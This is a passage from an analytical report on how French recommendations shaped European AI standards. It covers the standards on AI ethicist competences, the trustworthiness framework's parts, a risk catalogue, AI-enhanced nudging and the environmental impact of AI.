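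Under other rules, ethicists are "primarily" advisers, and a company must give any moral deliberation to an internal committee, never to one ethicist or even a group of them. The contract must protect the ethicist's independence. But organisations keep "complete discretion" over the scope of the job, so a company could hire a fully qualified ethicist and ask only for staff training.

The adviser's role closely matches what Panai told Byford about leaving decisions to a board. That suggests he influenced the text, although the group was already drafting it when he gave the interview and he may have been describing a shared view. The match is weaker evidence of French influence, because the workshops asked for a list of competences and took no position on who should make the moral judgement.

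Panai heads an association for the profession that the standard defines, so the checks on his influence matter. According to the draft, companies, government agencies, NGOs and consumer associations helped choose the competences. National bodies then voted on the text and approved it with comments. The editor published proposed responses to those comments in January 2026, and ETUC reported that experts had until 10 February to ask for reconsideration.

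National votes can be a serious obstacle. EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry in January 2026 because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. It drew 1,288 comments and could not skip the formal vote. EN 18274 therefore needed support well beyond Panai and France, though a successful vote does not show who wrote a particular clause.

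Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed EN 18274 as published in July 2026. Comments on the enquiry draft may have changed the required competences. EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), the Estonian catalogue entry, does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. EVS sells the standard for €24.80, and DIN charges at least €112.80 for the German version.

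Of the five texts, this is the finished standard that most closely matches a French recommendation. A member of the CN IA also appears to have co-led the work on it. But Panai had an EU fellowship for work on the same subject and his own professional reasons to pursue it, so the standard might well have gone ahead without the French workshops.

### prEN 18229: the trustworthiness framework

Trust was the first axis of AFNOR's roadmap, and French experts have helped draft the framework. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Patrick Bezombes and Panai among the fellows involved in Part 1, alongside Italian and Czech experts. It labels both Bezombes and Panai "convenor", but related pages use the same label for other experts, so the label does not identify the project leader.

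The project began on 9 April 2024 as a single text, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* described it as the planned "entry point" to more detailed standards on seven subjects. WG 4 defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. By February 2025 national bodies had sent more than 2,000 comments on the first draft, and ETUC reported that the group was meeting weekly to resolve them.

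In May 2025 JTC 21 opened a second part for accuracy and robustness, leaving logging, transparency and human oversight in the first. WG 4 finished its version of Part 1 in January 2026 and sent it to the Commission for review before the enquiry. The plan had changed again by March, when ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, listed a third part that combined transparency with human oversight. Panai's latest fellowship text gives each of the five subjects its own part.

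| Part | Subject | AI Act article | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | German draft listed for January 2027 | DIN |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | German draft dated September 2026 | DIN |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | In preparation | StandICT.eu |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | In preparation | StandICT.eu |

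Article 15 also covers cybersecurity, which JTC 21 is handling in a separate standard.

Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) requires a provider to work out which events its system should record, keep reassessing that choice, and store and protect the logs. The logs should help people analyse hazardous situations, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it after it goes on sale. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition in a station, must also log details such as the period of use, the reference database and the people who reviewed the results.

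### Would one or two parts be enough?

Panai argues that separate parts will save small firms money. He told StandICT.eu that a company with a narrow AI application could show conformity with "the one or two relevant parts" instead of a large standard full of requirements that do not apply to it.

For a high-risk system, this is wrong as a description of the firm's legal duties. Article 8 of the AI Act requires such systems to meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must provide logging, transparency and human oversight, manage risks, data and cybersecurity, and make its system accurate and robust enough for the purpose. If the firm follows only the parts on logging and oversight, it still has to show in some other way that it meets the other requirements. The Act does not impose these requirements on systems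 that are not high-risk.

Even Part 1 cannot be used alone, because its requirements incorporate by reference some or all of the content of the standards on quality management and risk management and of ISO/IEC 24970, the international text on logging. A firm that wanted to follow only the logging standard would therefore need at least four documents.

A single standard could also spare firms irrelevant requirements by stating which systems each clause covers. Part 1 already does this with its section on biometric identification.

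Separate parts have other advantages. A company that makes only a logging component could show customers that the component follows Part 1. A provider with its own well-tested methods for measuring accuracy could use the standards for everything else. The Commission could also cite a finished part while experts were still arguing about another, which matters because the programme has run so late. These are good reasons for the split, but small firms may still not pay less, since five documents may cost more than one.

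The split also weakens the case that France succeeded. The original framework was to include a method for adapting general requirements to particular stakeholders, sectors and applications. Participants in the French workshops had asked for something similar, a guide that would identify the characteristics relevant to each system and match them to standards. The parts' new scopes no longer mention such a method. JTC 21 is instead preparing a technical report on how its standards fit together, which may partly serve the same purpose. It is unclear from ETUC's newsletters whose comments led to the split, so France may have opposed, accepted or even proposed it.

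### The risk catalogue

Participants in the French workshops wanted the risk catalogue to cover legal, ethical and technical risks and to include tools for ranking them by severity and likelihood.

In May 2024 WG 2 planned to include the catalogue as an annex to prEN 18228, the risk management standard. ETUC reported that the catalogue would list sources of risk, the harm each could cause and possible ways to manage the risk. For example, an entry might have linked training data with too few older patients to missed diagnoses and suggested testing the system separately for each age group. A small company without a safety team could have started from such a list.

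The people ETUC named in connection with the catalogue had Dutch links. WG 2 was drawing on PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats designed by Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer based in the Netherlands. Koen Holtman, who is from the Netherlands, wrote a guide for contributors. Renaud di Francesco chaired the task group for the whole risk management standard until his death at the end of 2024, but ETUC did not mention a national body in its tribute to him. French experts may still have started the catalogue or written much of it.

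WG 2 later set the catalogue aside to finish the main standard sooner. In December 2025 ETUC said the group would resume work on the catalogue in 2026 as a separate project, using the earlier contributions. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list includes a planned technical report, not yet numbered, called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". Given its subject and timing, this is probably the catalogue's successor.

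If so, the French idea has survived in a weaker form. A technical report provides information and cannot set requirements, so it cannot give companies a presumption of conformity. A checklist may also be less useful than the planned catalogue, because it could list biased data as something for providers to consider without explaining what harm might follow or what to do about it.

The checklist project could also be delayed. In September 2025 the Technical Board postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the responsible working group had dealt with the comments from its public enquiries. ETUC reported that some JTC 21 experts were concerned about the Board's measures. The German enquiry on the risk management standard ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the Board counts the checklist as such a project, WG 2 will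 have to deal with those comments first.

In the meantime, providers must do much of the work themselves under the main standard. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process in which they identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. They must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The catalogue could have helped them find the hazards, but they would still have had to decide which risks to accept.

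### ISO/IEC 25029: AI-enhanced nudging

A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level and cakes on a lower shelf. AI can adapt the nudge to each person. For instance, a shopping app might learn that one customer buys on impulse late at night and send its offers then.

AFNOR had an expert group on ethics and nudging. An undated Futuribles author page, *DEVILLERS Laurence*, lists Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, as the group's co-chair. Her role and Panai's as co-convenor of JTC 21's nudging project are good evidence of French interest, but it is unclear whether the AFNOR group came before the European project.

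The first European proposal appears in *AI-enhanced Nudging*, a page from BSI, the British standards body. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI-enhanced nudging*, the reason for proposing a standard was that AI nudges can be so subtle and widespread that authorities struggle to enforce existing law, including the rules on personal data and unfair commercial practices. The standard would have set requirements for responsible design and helped develop methods for self-assessment and outside audits. It would have excluded digital nudges without AI, for which the designer is directly responsible.

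JTC 21 deleted that project on 24 October 2022. The subject then moved to SC 42, where a new project started on 20 April 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC. It went to the international working group on trustworthiness, to which Panai also contributes. According to CEN-CENELEC, the text returned to the European programme on 4 December 2024 as prEN ISO/IEC 25029, so that Europe could adopt the international version. WG 4 is responsible for it on the European side.

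The wording is better evidence of influence than the dates. The abstract of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* repeats the opening of the deleted European proposal almost word for word and defines AI-enhanced nudges in nearly the same terms. This is a concrete example of a European idea shaping an international text, which is what Panai says his work achieves. It is less certain that the idea was originally French, because the public version of the proposal does not name the country or expert behind it.

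The text also changed during the move. The international project is still meant to provide requirements for responsible nudging and indicators for measuring it, but its abstract no longer mentions outside audits or the difficulty of enforcing EU law. Leaving out EU law makes sense in a standard for countries outside the EU. Dropping outside audits would matter more to consumers, because a company trying to influence its customers has a reason to judge its own methods generously.

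The draft had reached public enquiry by July 2026. CEN-CENELEC lists the German comment period as 3 July to 3 September. The standard is not on the Commission's list of ten subjects. The AI Act separately bans harmful manipulation and deception, and the standard cannot make a prohibited practice legal.

### prEN 18287: environmental impact

Hub France IA's workshops recommended a method for assessing the environmental impact of an AI system over its whole life, including its energy use and carbon footprint. AFNOR has since published a specification on "frugal AI". Its brochure describes this document, AFNOR Spec 2314, as a practical guide with calculation methods and good practices for measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact, according to AFNOR. The ecology ministry has a visible connection with it. In slides from an April 2025 conference, ATEE (2025) named Juliette Fropier, who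 is responsible for AI at the ministry's Ecolab, on the page about the specification. (The slides give its number as 2310.)

WG 4 had begun preliminary work on sustainable AI by May 2024. In February 2025 ETUC listed the group's project as "Frugal AI" and said that the group was working with other international bodies and with the AI Action Summit, which France hosted that month. The French specification uses the same term, which suggests that French experts or officials had influenced the group's thinking. By November 2025, when ETUC reported that the formal project had been approved, its title referred to "Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" and no longer to frugality.

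Some European interest also did not depend on the French specification. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* describes an earlier technical report on measuring AI's environmental impact throughout development, deployment and use. The report covers emissions from electricity and the rest of a technology's life cycle, as well as emissions that AI might help avoid. A European group that already had this report could have decided to write a standard without any French request.

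The wording of the project's title has become more demanding. In 2025 the title included "guidelines and metrics", but Portail Qualité's July 2026 list has "requirements and guidance" for evaluating environmental impact. The project was still under development then, and the list names no project leader. Like the standards on ethicists and nudging, the project falls outside the Commission's ten subjects.

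The European title also covers less than AFNOR's specification, which aims to reduce the impact as well as measure it, though the European text may still include advice on reductions. Once the enquiry draft is available, readers can compare its calculation methods with AFNOR's. Shared formulas, or the same unusual choices about which emissions to count, would be much better evidence of French influence than a shared interest in the environment.
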